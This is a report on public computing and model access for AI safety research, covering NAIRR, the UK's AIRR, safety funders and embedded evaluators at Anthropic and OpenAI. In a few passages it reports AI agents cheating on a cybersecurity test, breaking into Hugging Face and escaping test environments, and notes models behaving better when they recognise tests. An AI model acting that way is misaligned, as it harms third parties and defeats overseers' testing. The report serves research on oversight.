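The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, objected to the idea of a national resource before the pilot began. It expected the government to rent much of the computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Public money would then strengthen companies that already dominate AI, and academics would come to depend on their platforms.

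Supporters reply that academics depend on these companies even more without a public alternative. Senator Cory Booker, a sponsor of S. 4441, said the bill would stop a few large companies from shaping the future of AI research by themselves. NSF argues that neither government nor industry could fill the gap alone.

The pilot has mostly avoided the outcome that AI Now feared. Its main GPU systems belong to universities, and the cloud companies have donated credits. Researchers can depend more on publicly owned machines than on donated credits. Three of the cloud services have had pauses, and a team that has built its software around one company's cloud may have to move it when the credits run out.

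Some companies still have influence when the computers are publicly owned. NVIDIA makes the GPUs in all five of the newer systems, so it profits whether NSF buys machines or rents them. The Business Software Alliance and another industry group support the CREATE AI Act, presumably because their members expect to benefit.

The objection would be stronger if Congress funded something close to the original $2.6 billion plan. Renting would then be the quickest way to expand, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could supply far more GPUs than university centres can. A safety researcher who needs only an open-weight model could work equally well on either kind of machine, but a university machine would be the safer choice for someone investigating the company that owns the cloud.

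## What do the United Kingdom, other countries and safety funders provide?

Britain gives researchers free time on two public supercomputers through the AI Research Resource (AIRR). A university safety group whose application succeeds can expect up to 10,000 GPU-hours about a month after applying. AIRR also makes much larger awards, but mostly to start-ups and to scientists who use AI in fields such as medicine and nuclear fusion. Some funders support only safety research. They have less to give, but safety projects do not have to compete with other fields for it.

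### Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith

AIRR's main machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the UK's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), says it has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with an H100-generation GPU. That is four times as many GPUs as NAIRR's five newer systems combined. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* puts the cost at £225 million (roughly $300 million), about three-fifths of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

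The second machine is in Cambridge. Until recently it was Dawn, which had about 1,024 Intel chips, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In January 2026, DSIT promised £36 million for a sixfold expansion with AMD's MI355X chips by the spring (press release, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). The result appears to be Zenith, a new system that AMD, Dell and the British company StackHPC built. UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith in its instructions to applicants on 15 October 2026, so most researchers probably got the new chips some months late.

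Zenith could be especially useful for interpretability. An MI355X has 288 GB of memory, more than three times as much as an H100, so eight have 2,304 GB. Even with the usual 80 per cent allowance, that is enough for the 4-bit version of Kimi K3, which is too large for NDIF's server. Researchers may have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, though the eDIF trial suggests the changes can be small.

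The government plans to spend more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times as large by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 of its current chips. OpenAI was already using the equivalent of sixteen times that number at the end of 2025. Other countries are also building supercomputers. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer ranking in the year to November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

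### What 10,000 GPU-hours amounts to

University researchers normally enter AIRR by the Gateway route, which has no closing date. It offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours on either machine, for use within three months:

91 days × 24 hours = 2,184 hours

10,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,184 hours = 4.6 GPUs

A full Gateway award therefore equals fewer than five GPUs running continuously for three months. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could already use four, although usually older ones. Projects that have used over 90 per cent of their time can ask once for another 50 per cent, which would bring the total to 15,000 GPU-hours, or fewer than seven GPUs running continuously over the same period.

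The main advantage over a university's own machines is that a project can use many GPUs at once, such as 64 for six and a half days, which few departments could manage. A researcher who needs memory more than speed does better on Zenith, because UKRI offers the same number of GPU-hours on both systems. Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits fits on four MI355X chips with the usual allowance. Four chips use 8,736 GPU-hours in three months, so one award could in principle keep the model loaded throughout. In practice, the team would probably have to reload it at intervals, because supercomputing centres usually limit the length of a single job.

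Staff at UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) quickly review Gateway applications. They ask whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and whom that will benefit, and how it supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities. UKRI's examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and explain their decisions. A study of jailbreaks or model internals could fit that description, though UKRI does not list AI safety by name.

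The reviewers then sort applications into three tiers. Every two weeks, they award the available time, starting with the top tier. If there is not enough for everyone, they award it partly by lottery and give priority to people who have never used AIRR. Applications in the middle tier may also enter a lottery. A good proposal can therefore lose by chance, and a group that wants a second award is at a disadvantage. Still, the process is much quicker than a full NAIRR research request.

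The award doesn't include any money, so a university group needs another grant to pay its staff. Companies and other non-academic organisations must also pay part of the project's cost. The award can cover at most 70 per cent of that cost for a small organisation doing feasibility studies or industrial research. This could affect independent safety organisations, many of which are small non-profits without a university's status.

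### The larger awards

Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes: Gateway, Rapid Access and AI Open Access. An earlier route, Innovator, has closed.

| Route | Intended for | GPU-hours per project | Period | GPUs running continuously | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to 4.6 | Open |
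| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized businesses | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to 9 | Open |
| Innovator | Larger AI projects | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 | Closed January 2026 |
| AI Open Access | Universities, companies and public bodies working on AI for science | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6–320 | Closed July 2026 |

Rapid Access is for registered businesses developing products that are not yet on sale, so academics have only Gateway when no larger call is open. A project that needs 30,000 GPU-hours has no obvious route at any time. In July 2026, the government also posted a call for cloud access on the programme's official page, *AI Research Resource* (2026).

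AI Open Access can support far more ambitious work. Its largest award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would be enough to train Pythia-6.9B from scratch dozens of times. A team could, for instance, train many copies, each with a different planted flaw, and compare how the flaws develop. However, training Llama 3.1 405B took roughly twenty times as many GPU-hours as the award provides.

The call had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, enough for five awards of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum. According to *AI open access call* (2026), applicants reviewed up to five of one another's proposals, and anyone who failed to return their reviews was automatically rejected. Reviewers came from different pools, so applicants could not improve their own chances by marking down a rival. The leader of an academic project had to be a lecturer or equivalent, so a doctoral student could take part but not lead.

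The call's choice of subjects was a greater difficulty for safety researchers. It gave priority to engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". The last included new algorithms and software tools, so a safety team could have applied under it. But the team would have had to persuade reviewers, who were themselves applicants and many of them probably natural scientists, that research on deceptive models advanced scientific discovery.

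Earlier calls had similar priorities. *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science* offered 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours for work in the government's AI for science areas. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited university researchers to propose short projects in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, or defence and national security. Safety projects could have counted as fundamental AI research, but applicants had only a week to respond.

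Some safety researchers use AIRR's machines. The developers of vLLM-Lens tested it on the Isambard cluster, and Scientific Computing World's *Isambard-AI marks first year with 1,000 research projects and major AI breakthroughs* lists AI safety among the areas Isambard-AI has supported. But AIRR does not seem to publish how much of its computing time goes to safety research.

### What the evaluation found

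In November 2026, BIST published an evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. The contract cost £265,224 and ran from February 2025 to March 2026, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts. Isambard-AI entered full service in July 2025, so the evaluation probably covers little more than the supercomputer's first eight months of full service.

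London Economics was broadly positive about AIRR. Salmon reports that it called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" and found that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. In a survey, the vast majority of users said that AIRR's benefits outweighed the time and resources it took to get access, and about two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. Salmon doesn't say how many people replied, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these shares.

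AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period London Economics studied, but the consultancy warned that demand was already beginning to look constrained by capacity as the government allocated more time, especially to start-ups. The University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, counts around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the system's first year, and the director of its supercomputing centre said use had exceeded expectations. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 414 projects, which include only university projects and cover a different period.

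Even if capacity met demand, researchers may need more computing time than they requested, because Gateway applicants cannot ask for more than 10,000 GPU-hours. A team that needs 100,000 either asks for a tenth of that or doesn't apply, so the requests understate its needs.

A survey of users also leaves out people whose applications failed and people who never applied. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources*, a planning note from a British project on shared computing, says that surprisingly few AI researchers use large shared machines. It suggests as possible reasons that most training material is written for people with sole control of a machine, that many researchers prefer interactive notebooks to queued jobs, and that they want results immediately. SHAREing presents these as hypotheses, and a survey of satisfied users could not test them.

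Such a survey also cannot show what users would have done without AIRR. Some would have rented GPUs, used a university cluster or run a smaller version of the experiment. To measure AIRR's effect, evaluators could compare applicants who narrowly won time with those who narrowly missed it. The lotteries make this unusually easy because they choose at random between applications that reviewers considered about equally good. Measuring the effect on safety research would require enough safety projects in each group.

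London Economics was contracted to consider whether AIRR had led to "safer AI", more scientific output, a more skilled workforce and wider adoption of AI. Salmon's account describes benefits for innovation, skills and partnerships between universities and industry, but none for safety. Eight months may be too short to find safety benefits.

BIST also published a forecast by another consultancy, Technopolis, that British demand for AI computing will rise from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in H100s, to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The starting figure looks far too high as an estimate of actual use, because it would take about 4 million H100s running all year, more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind had combined at the end of 2025.

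Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of current demand. On its own figures, 15 per cent of demand would be at least 5 billion GPU-hours, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply, so the estimate may instead reflect how survey respondents divided their computing between sources. Technopolis acknowledges that its survey probably over-represents people who already use national facilities. Academics in the survey got just under a third of their reported computing from those facilities, so even this group does most of its computing elsewhere.

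### Competition from start-ups

The start-ups London Economics is concerned about receive computing time from Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that invests in British AI companies. DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, published in April 2026, announced computing time for six companies, with up to 1 million GPU-hours each. That maximum equals a hundred full Gateway awards. If all six received it, they would use about an eighth of Isambard-AI's annual supply.

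Sherman (2026), in *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, reports that Sovereign AI received more than 200 applications in three months for a total of 67 million GPU-hours. The most Isambard-AI can supply in a year is:

5,448 GPUs × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU-hours

The reported requests are 1.4 times that amount, and the real supply is lower because machines need maintenance and some GPUs are always idle between jobs.

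The government does not appear to have published the 67 million figure. Sherman works for io.net, a company that sells computing power and could benefit if readers believe there is a shortage. The figure is still plausible, since it comes to about 335,000 GPU-hours per application, a third of the maximum. But because the time is free, companies have little reason to request less than they might use, so their requests probably overstate what they need.

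Academics could lose computing time to these companies even without a formal policy change. Gateway's fortnightly awards depend on how busy the machines are, so heavy use by start-ups leaves less time for new projects. Under the AI Open Access rules, UKRI and BIST can also pause a project for high-priority work or urgent national needs.

### Europe and Canada

In the European Union, the public body EuroHPC gives out time on the supercomputers behind its AI Factories, centres that help researchers and companies use AI. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. EuroHPC's quickest AI Factory routes are for companies, but university researchers can apply through a separate call for AI in science. The EU also plans up to seven much larger "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of EU and national money. ITPro's *Applications open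 for EU AI gigafactories* lists academics among the intended users. Construction will not start until late 2027, so a safety researcher is unlikely to use one before 2028.

Canada is at a similar stage. ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* describes a large public supercomputer for researchers and industry, but its open call for applications is for organisations that want to build it. *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) also describes a future system. For now, university researchers depend on the existing academic clusters, which the Digital Research Alliance of Canada coordinates. The strategy sets aside up to C$200 million to expand existing public computing. According to *Canadian sovereign AI*, a page of notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, the Alliance has been awarded $85 million for 2025 to 2027. The same page records a commitment of up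 to C$240 million to the company Cohere for a data center.

### Funds for safety research

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds research on keeping AI systems under human control and in line with their developers' intentions. Its first call offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services promised up to £5 million in cloud credits. At $2 per GPU-hour, £5 million would buy over 3 million GPU-hours, although Amazon usually charges more.

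By February 2026, the Alignment Project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and AISI had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. AISI planned a second round for that summer. The Alignment Project suits many academics better than AIRR does, because it accepts applicants from outside Britain and its grants can pay salaries as well as computing costs. But part of the money comes from frontier laboratories, whose models some researchers may want to criticise.

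The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, set up a cluster that safety researchers can use for free. Early on, the organisation described it as having 256 A100s. If an H100 is about twice as fast as an A100, the cluster could supply the equivalent of 1.1 million H100-hours a year. That is less than the largest single AI Open Access award, but the whole cluster is reserved for safety researchers, and 256 A100s have enough memory to hold even Kimi K3.

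Some funders combine money with computing time. In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety, along with computing support from the Center for AI Safety and credits for OpenAI's models. That same month, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) opened a $40 million call for technical safety research, which closed in April. It was willing to fund anything from model credits to the launch of a new research organisation.

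Cash may be more useful to a small team than time on a supercomputer. A $100,000 grant buys 50,000 GPU-hours at the usual rental price, as many as the smallest AI Open Access award provides. The team can rent the GPUs the same day, stop when an experiment fails and spend the remaining money on something else.

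## Can outside researchers study the inside of proprietary models?

No frontier laboratory appears to let academics apply to read the activations or gradients of its proprietary models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation of NDIF, which can host open-weight models but not GPT-4 or Claude. They invite companies to offer their own models through a similar system, but none seems to have accepted. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted a few evaluators, chosen by the companies, to work in-house on agreed questions.

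### What researchers asked for

Bucknall and Trager set out the case for structured access in October 2023. They divided access into five kinds:

- **Sampling:** sending prompts and receiving answers, ideally with the probability of each possible token
- **Fine-tuning:** using examples, and ideally a training objective, that the researcher chooses
- **Inspecting:** reading parameters, activations or gradients
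- **Modifying:** changing parameters or activations
- **Background information:** training data, earlier versions, related models of other sizes, and details of how the developer built the model

Bucknall and Trager then checked which kinds of model access 66 safety papers had used. Researchers at private firms wrote 37 of the papers, and 26 of those studied only models that their own organisation had built. Academics wrote 18, and just one of those had such access. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied solely on a company's programming interface. The sample exaggerates industry's share of safety research, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited those.

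Of twelve researchers interviewed, seven, all based mainly at universities, said that access often decided which projects they took on. Eight complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. A line of documentation would have prevented a mistake by one researcher, who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback and learned after publishing that the model had never had that training.

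In January 2024, Casper and colleagues made a similar argument about audits. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. With black-box access, the auditor can compare answers only for the prompts they think of. With access to activations, the model's internal numbers, they can also train a small classifier to detect the user's politics. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to politics. If one does, the information is present, but the auditor needs to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses that information.

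Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because black-box testing shows how a system behaves in practice, works for any design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It leaves open when auditors need more, so it conflicts less than it seems to with arguments for deeper access.

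The calls for deeper access come from a fairly small group of researchers. Bucknall, David Bau of NDIF and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research all helped write the paper by Casper and colleagues. Apollo now evaluates models inside OpenAI. Others can easily check the group's technical claims on open-weight models, but several papers with overlapping authors are weak evidence of how widely researchers share their priorities.

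### What companies have adopted since

Bucknall and Trager recommended a special interface that would give researchers access to token probabilities, stable model versions, fine-tuning, families of related models and better documentation. They left out activations and parameters because these were sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. One interviewee said that no interpretability technique was yet practical for the largest models.

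The second reason, model size, has since become much weaker, though secrecy is still a problem. Goodfire has collected activations from a trillion-parameter open-weight model, so size alone no longer rules out this kind of work.

Companies have met some of the other requests. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper. But a year after Bucknall and Trager's report, Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) still asked companies for clear version labels and a structured access programme that gave researchers enough access, and recommended that an independent body run such a programme.

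### How a company could host its own model

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposed a network of hosts that all accept experiments written with NNsight. NDIF would serve open-weight models, and companies or third parties they trust would serve closed ones. A researcher would send an experiment to the model's host and receive the results, but never the parameters.

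A researcher who wants to know whether a lie detector works on a proprietary model could write and debug the code on an open-weight model, then send it to the company. The company's server would run the model on a set of true and false statements, read one layer's activations, train the detector on some of the statements and test it on the rest. It could return only the detector's accuracy.

Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train such a detector without seeing the activations. If the researcher also wanted a copy of the detector, the download would be small. A simple detector takes up about 16 KB for a layer with 8,192 activations per token, as in Llama 3.1 70B.

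Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and the company runs them on the real one. This suits researchers who already know what to measure, but exploratory work would be much harder, because interpretability researchers often find errors and new ideas by looking at raw activations.

### Could a user reconstruct the parameters?

Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could infer a model's parameters approximately. The reason is simple algebra. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of numbers, x, by a table of parameters, W:

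y = Wx

In the multiplication y = Wx, setting one entry of x to 1 and the rest to 0 makes the output y equal to one column of W. In Llama 3.1 8B, the final multiplication in each MLP turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so 14,336 such tests would reveal all 58.7 million parameters in that step. Hiding the parameters therefore doesn't keep them secret if users can set and read activations freely.

Bau's answer is to limit how much data can leave the server. An attacker has to download roughly as much information as they recover. The 58.7 million parameters take up 117 MB at 16 bits, and a trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB. If all users together could download 10 GB a day, copying the whole model would take:

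2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB a day = 200 days

A rough copy of the model, at 4 bits per weight, would take 50 days to download. Either attempt would use up the download limit for all users the whole time, so the host would almost certainly notice. The limit has to apply to all users combined, because otherwise a thief with a hundred accounts could download a hundred times as much. A legitimate experiment like the lie detector would use very little of it.

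The limit cannot stop someone from stealing a small subset of the model's parameters, but Casper and colleagues think this would pose little security risk. The limit also doesn't stop imitation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Ordinary customers can already attempt that, although access to activations might make it more efficient.

### Trade secrets, misuse and cost

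A model's architecture is harder to hide than its parameters. The skeleton that NNsight puts on the researcher's computer would reveal much of a proprietary model's architecture, a problem that one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees raised in 2023. Frontier laboratories guard these details closely, and Anthropic withholds model architecture even from the evaluators it has given the most access.

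A company could keep its model's architecture secret and still let researchers take measurements at a few fixed points, such as halfway through the model. It could also return scores instead of activation vectors, whose length reveals the size of a layer. This access would be enough to test many detectors, but not to trace a computation through individual neurons.

The company would also have to restrict the code it accepts. NNsight now sends Python, and few companies would run outsiders' code on machines that hold parameters worth billions of dollars. The limited set of operations in NDIF's original intervention graph would be a safer starting point.

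Misuse is a separate danger, because an intervention that helps a researcher understand why a model refuses harmful requests may also switch off the refusals. The company could return measurements without the model's text, log every request and admit only vetted users. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving more trusted researchers more sensitive access and having a board independent of the company's own research decide who gets it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, also proposes time limits and a matrix that matches kinds of access to their risks.

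However, logs expose outside researchers' unpublished ideas to the company, including plans to reveal flaws in its product. Bau's solution is a host that competes with neither side, but the company must then trust another organisation with its parameters.

Casper and colleagues prefer that auditors who need unrestricted access work in on-site rooms. They compare these auditors to the more than 300 inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency employs to visit nuclear facilities, and to financial auditors, who work under confidentiality rules. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass secrets to competitors, since AI companies constantly recruit from one another.

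The GPUs would be affordable. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits needs about thirty-two H100s with the usual memory allowance:

32 GPUs × $2 an hour × 8,760 hours = about $560,000 a year

That is roughly 0.001 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. Engineers and security reviews would probably cost more than the GPUs, but even several million dollars a year would be a small expense for a company of this size. Secrecy and the lack of commercial reward are more plausible reasons than cost for why no company has built the service.

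### What academics can apply for now

Most company support for academics pays for ordinary use of a model. For example, Bucknall and Trager mention an OpenAI programme that subsidises researchers' access. That programme does not appear to include access to activations or gradients, and neither do the companies' offers through NAIRR or any research programme at Google.

Fine-tuning a proprietary model through the company's interface gives researchers slightly more access than prompting it. They can test whether training on a few harmful examples undoes the model's safeguards. But the gradients stay on the company's computers and researchers see only how the new version behaves, so they cannot find out what changed inside it.

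A fellowship can make an outside researcher a temporary insider at an AI company. The company still chooses the fellows and decides which systems they may use, so a fellowship is no substitute for access that any qualified group can request.

Even black-box testing can carry a legal risk. Researchers who try to provoke dangerous answers may break a company's terms of use, and automated monitors can mistake them for criminals. The company may suspend their accounts mid-study. In 2024, Mozilla mapped companies' enforcement rules and vulnerability-reporting procedures. Researchers can use these procedures to report flaws, but their protection comes from a safe harbour, a company's promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith. Companies often make this promise for conventional security bugs. Researchers need to check whether it also covers tests of a model's behaviour, because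 a jailbreak may not count as a security bug.

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns that AI company employees may soon work with much better models than external safety researchers can use. The author wants equal access mainly so that outsiders can use the best AI systems as tools for safety research. Credits for a public model would not give them this access if the company kept its strongest model internal.

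### The September pledges

Security incidents increased the pressure on companies to admit outsiders. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September.

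For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, more than public access. METR could use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. The companies also supplied confidential information and decided how much of it METR could publish.

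Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model only when it is nearly finished is too late. A model may cause harm inside the company months before its release, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. Outsiders also need to know whether the company monitors its models properly, which they cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it benefits if companies accept the argument, but the Hugging Face break-in is good evidence for it because the agents did the damage during internal testing.

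### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

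OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing an AI safety agreement with four organisations. ITPro reports that, depending on the evaluation, the organisations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model from different stages of training, and may talk to staff (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
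| Anthropic | METR | Risks and safety practices | Six people; may publish, subject to redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models undermine their own alignment or the company's controls | Six people for four months |
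| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for Apollo and Transluce. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its project is the most likely to involve activations. Evaluators who receive a model's intermediate versions could in principle calculate activations and gradients from them, if OpenAI's rules allow it.

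Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

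Anthropic's programme has already produced a substantial report, which also clearly shows the programme's limits. In November, METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell where they have to take its word.

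Independence is another weak point because the companies choose their evaluators. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no evaluator should have other significant business with the laboratory it assesses.

### Why this doesn't open the models to academics

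None of the six organisations in the table is a university, and the arrangements are negotiated partnerships, with no open call for research proposals. A doctoral student with an interpretability method cannot use these arrangements to test it on Claude or GPT. European rules may not change this soon. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give external evaluators appropriate access, but what that means in practice is unclear, and the code concerns evaluations of particular models, not academic research in general.

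The terms would suit few academics anyway. Six weeks or four months is short for a university project, and a paper with its main evidence redacted would have trouble passing peer review. Evaluators can accept such limits because their job is to judge one company's risks. An academic studying how language models represent deception needs results that other laboratories can repeat, so an open-weight model is better even if it is somewhat less capable.

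Academics could still study proprietary models indirectly. A university group could develop a deception detector on an open-weight model through NDIF, publish the code and ask an evaluator inside OpenAI or Anthropic to run it on the company's own models. The company would have to agree, and the group might learn little more than whether the detector worked. But that would show whether a method developed on open models also works on closed ones, which the group could not find out with any amount of public computing time.

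## Which safety questions can be studied with these facilities, and what has been found?

Public facilities have been most useful for research on the internals of open-weight models. They have also supported work on training methods, but only far below frontier scale. The best-known experiments with deliberately flawed models needed so little hardware that they hardly required a shared facility. Tests of AI agents depend mostly on how many tokens the testers can pay for. It is much harder to tell how much of this research would not have happened without the facilities.

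### Belief tracking in Llama 3.1 405B

To deceive people, a model probably needs some internal record of what they believe. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 14B keep such a record. The paper covers reasoning about beliefs in general rather than deception, but its results could help people who build lie detectors.

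The team wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee. The model must state what a character believes a given container holds. If the characters cannot see each other, the right answer for the other character's container is "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. To answer the question, the model uses the labels of the character and container to find the label of the right drink, then uses that label to retrieve the word. They call each of these steps a lookback, because attention returns to an earlier token to collect information.

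The team tested the theory with activation patching. They wrote a second story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activations at the final token of this story into the model's run on the original story, whose correct answer was "coffee".

In Llama 3 70B, copying the activations after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 test cases, so the model had already retrieved the word by then. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is correct in neither story. The theory predicts this because the activations at those layers carry only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

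This is strong evidence that the labels exist and affect the answer. However, the team tested only stories that the model had answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't explain how belief tracking fails.

The team stored Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits per parameter, which takes up 405 GB and fits on one server with eight H100s. They ran their experiments with NNsight, and several of them work at Northeastern, NDIF's home university. This doesn't show that they used NDIF's servers, because NNsight also runs on a laboratory's own machines. The *NDIF* abstract for neuroscientists lists insights into how models reason about other minds among the results of research "using NDIF". That probably refers to this work, but the abstract counts the NNsight library as part of NDIF, so "using NDIF" could mean using only the library.

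### How many papers used NDIF's servers?

NDIF's own figures do not separate the NDIF service from the NNsight library. An unofficial copy of the project's home page gives a combined total of more than 110 published papers for NDIF and NNsight. On another page, NDIF counts 32 papers under the heading "Research Using NDIF", and on a third it claims more than 1,000 research citations and over 100 universities and laboratories.

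The 32 papers, a little under a third of the 110, look like the best estimate of remote use. But on the same page, NDIF asks researchers to report any work that used "NNsight or NDIF resources", so some of the 32 may have used only the library. NDIF also has an automated tool for finding papers, which it describes as cataloguing those "citing or using" either one, and a paper can cite NDIF without running anything on it. The count may also miss people who used the servers and never said so.

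NDIF could settle the question fairly easily by matching its user records against the author lists of published papers. Outsiders could search researchers' published code for the `remote=True` setting, but finding it would show only that the researchers had prepared a remote run. Someone would then have to decide which papers concern safety, since much interpretability research is done for other purposes.

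It is still hard to identify a safety study that certainly used NDIF to run a model with more than 70 billion parameters. The closest candidate is Prakash and colleagues' work on the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which is only loosely about safety.

### Safety-related work on public supercomputers

Ordinary allocations are better documented because authors usually have to acknowledge them. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) acknowledges computing time on the Expanse machine in San Diego and Delta in Illinois, allocated through ACCESS. Steering and monitoring both require access to a model's internals. Steering means changing the model's activations to push its answers towards or away from some behaviour, and monitoring means reading the activations for signs of trouble.

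*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) concerns models that reason in activations instead of written text and then explain that reasoning in words. Safety researchers are interested in this because evaluators such as METR read a model's chain of thought for warning signs. If the reasoning moves into activations, evaluators have nothing to read unless the model can explain itself accurately.

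The project used Delta and DeltaAI through four ACCESS allocations, and the NAIRR pilot supplied time on the Frontera supercomputer in Texas, Amazon cloud services and access to OpenAI's models. Its many funders included a generative AI safety centre at the University of Illinois, but the goal in its impact statement is simply to advance machine learning, so someone counting safety projects could reasonably include it or leave it out.

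### Planting flaws in small models

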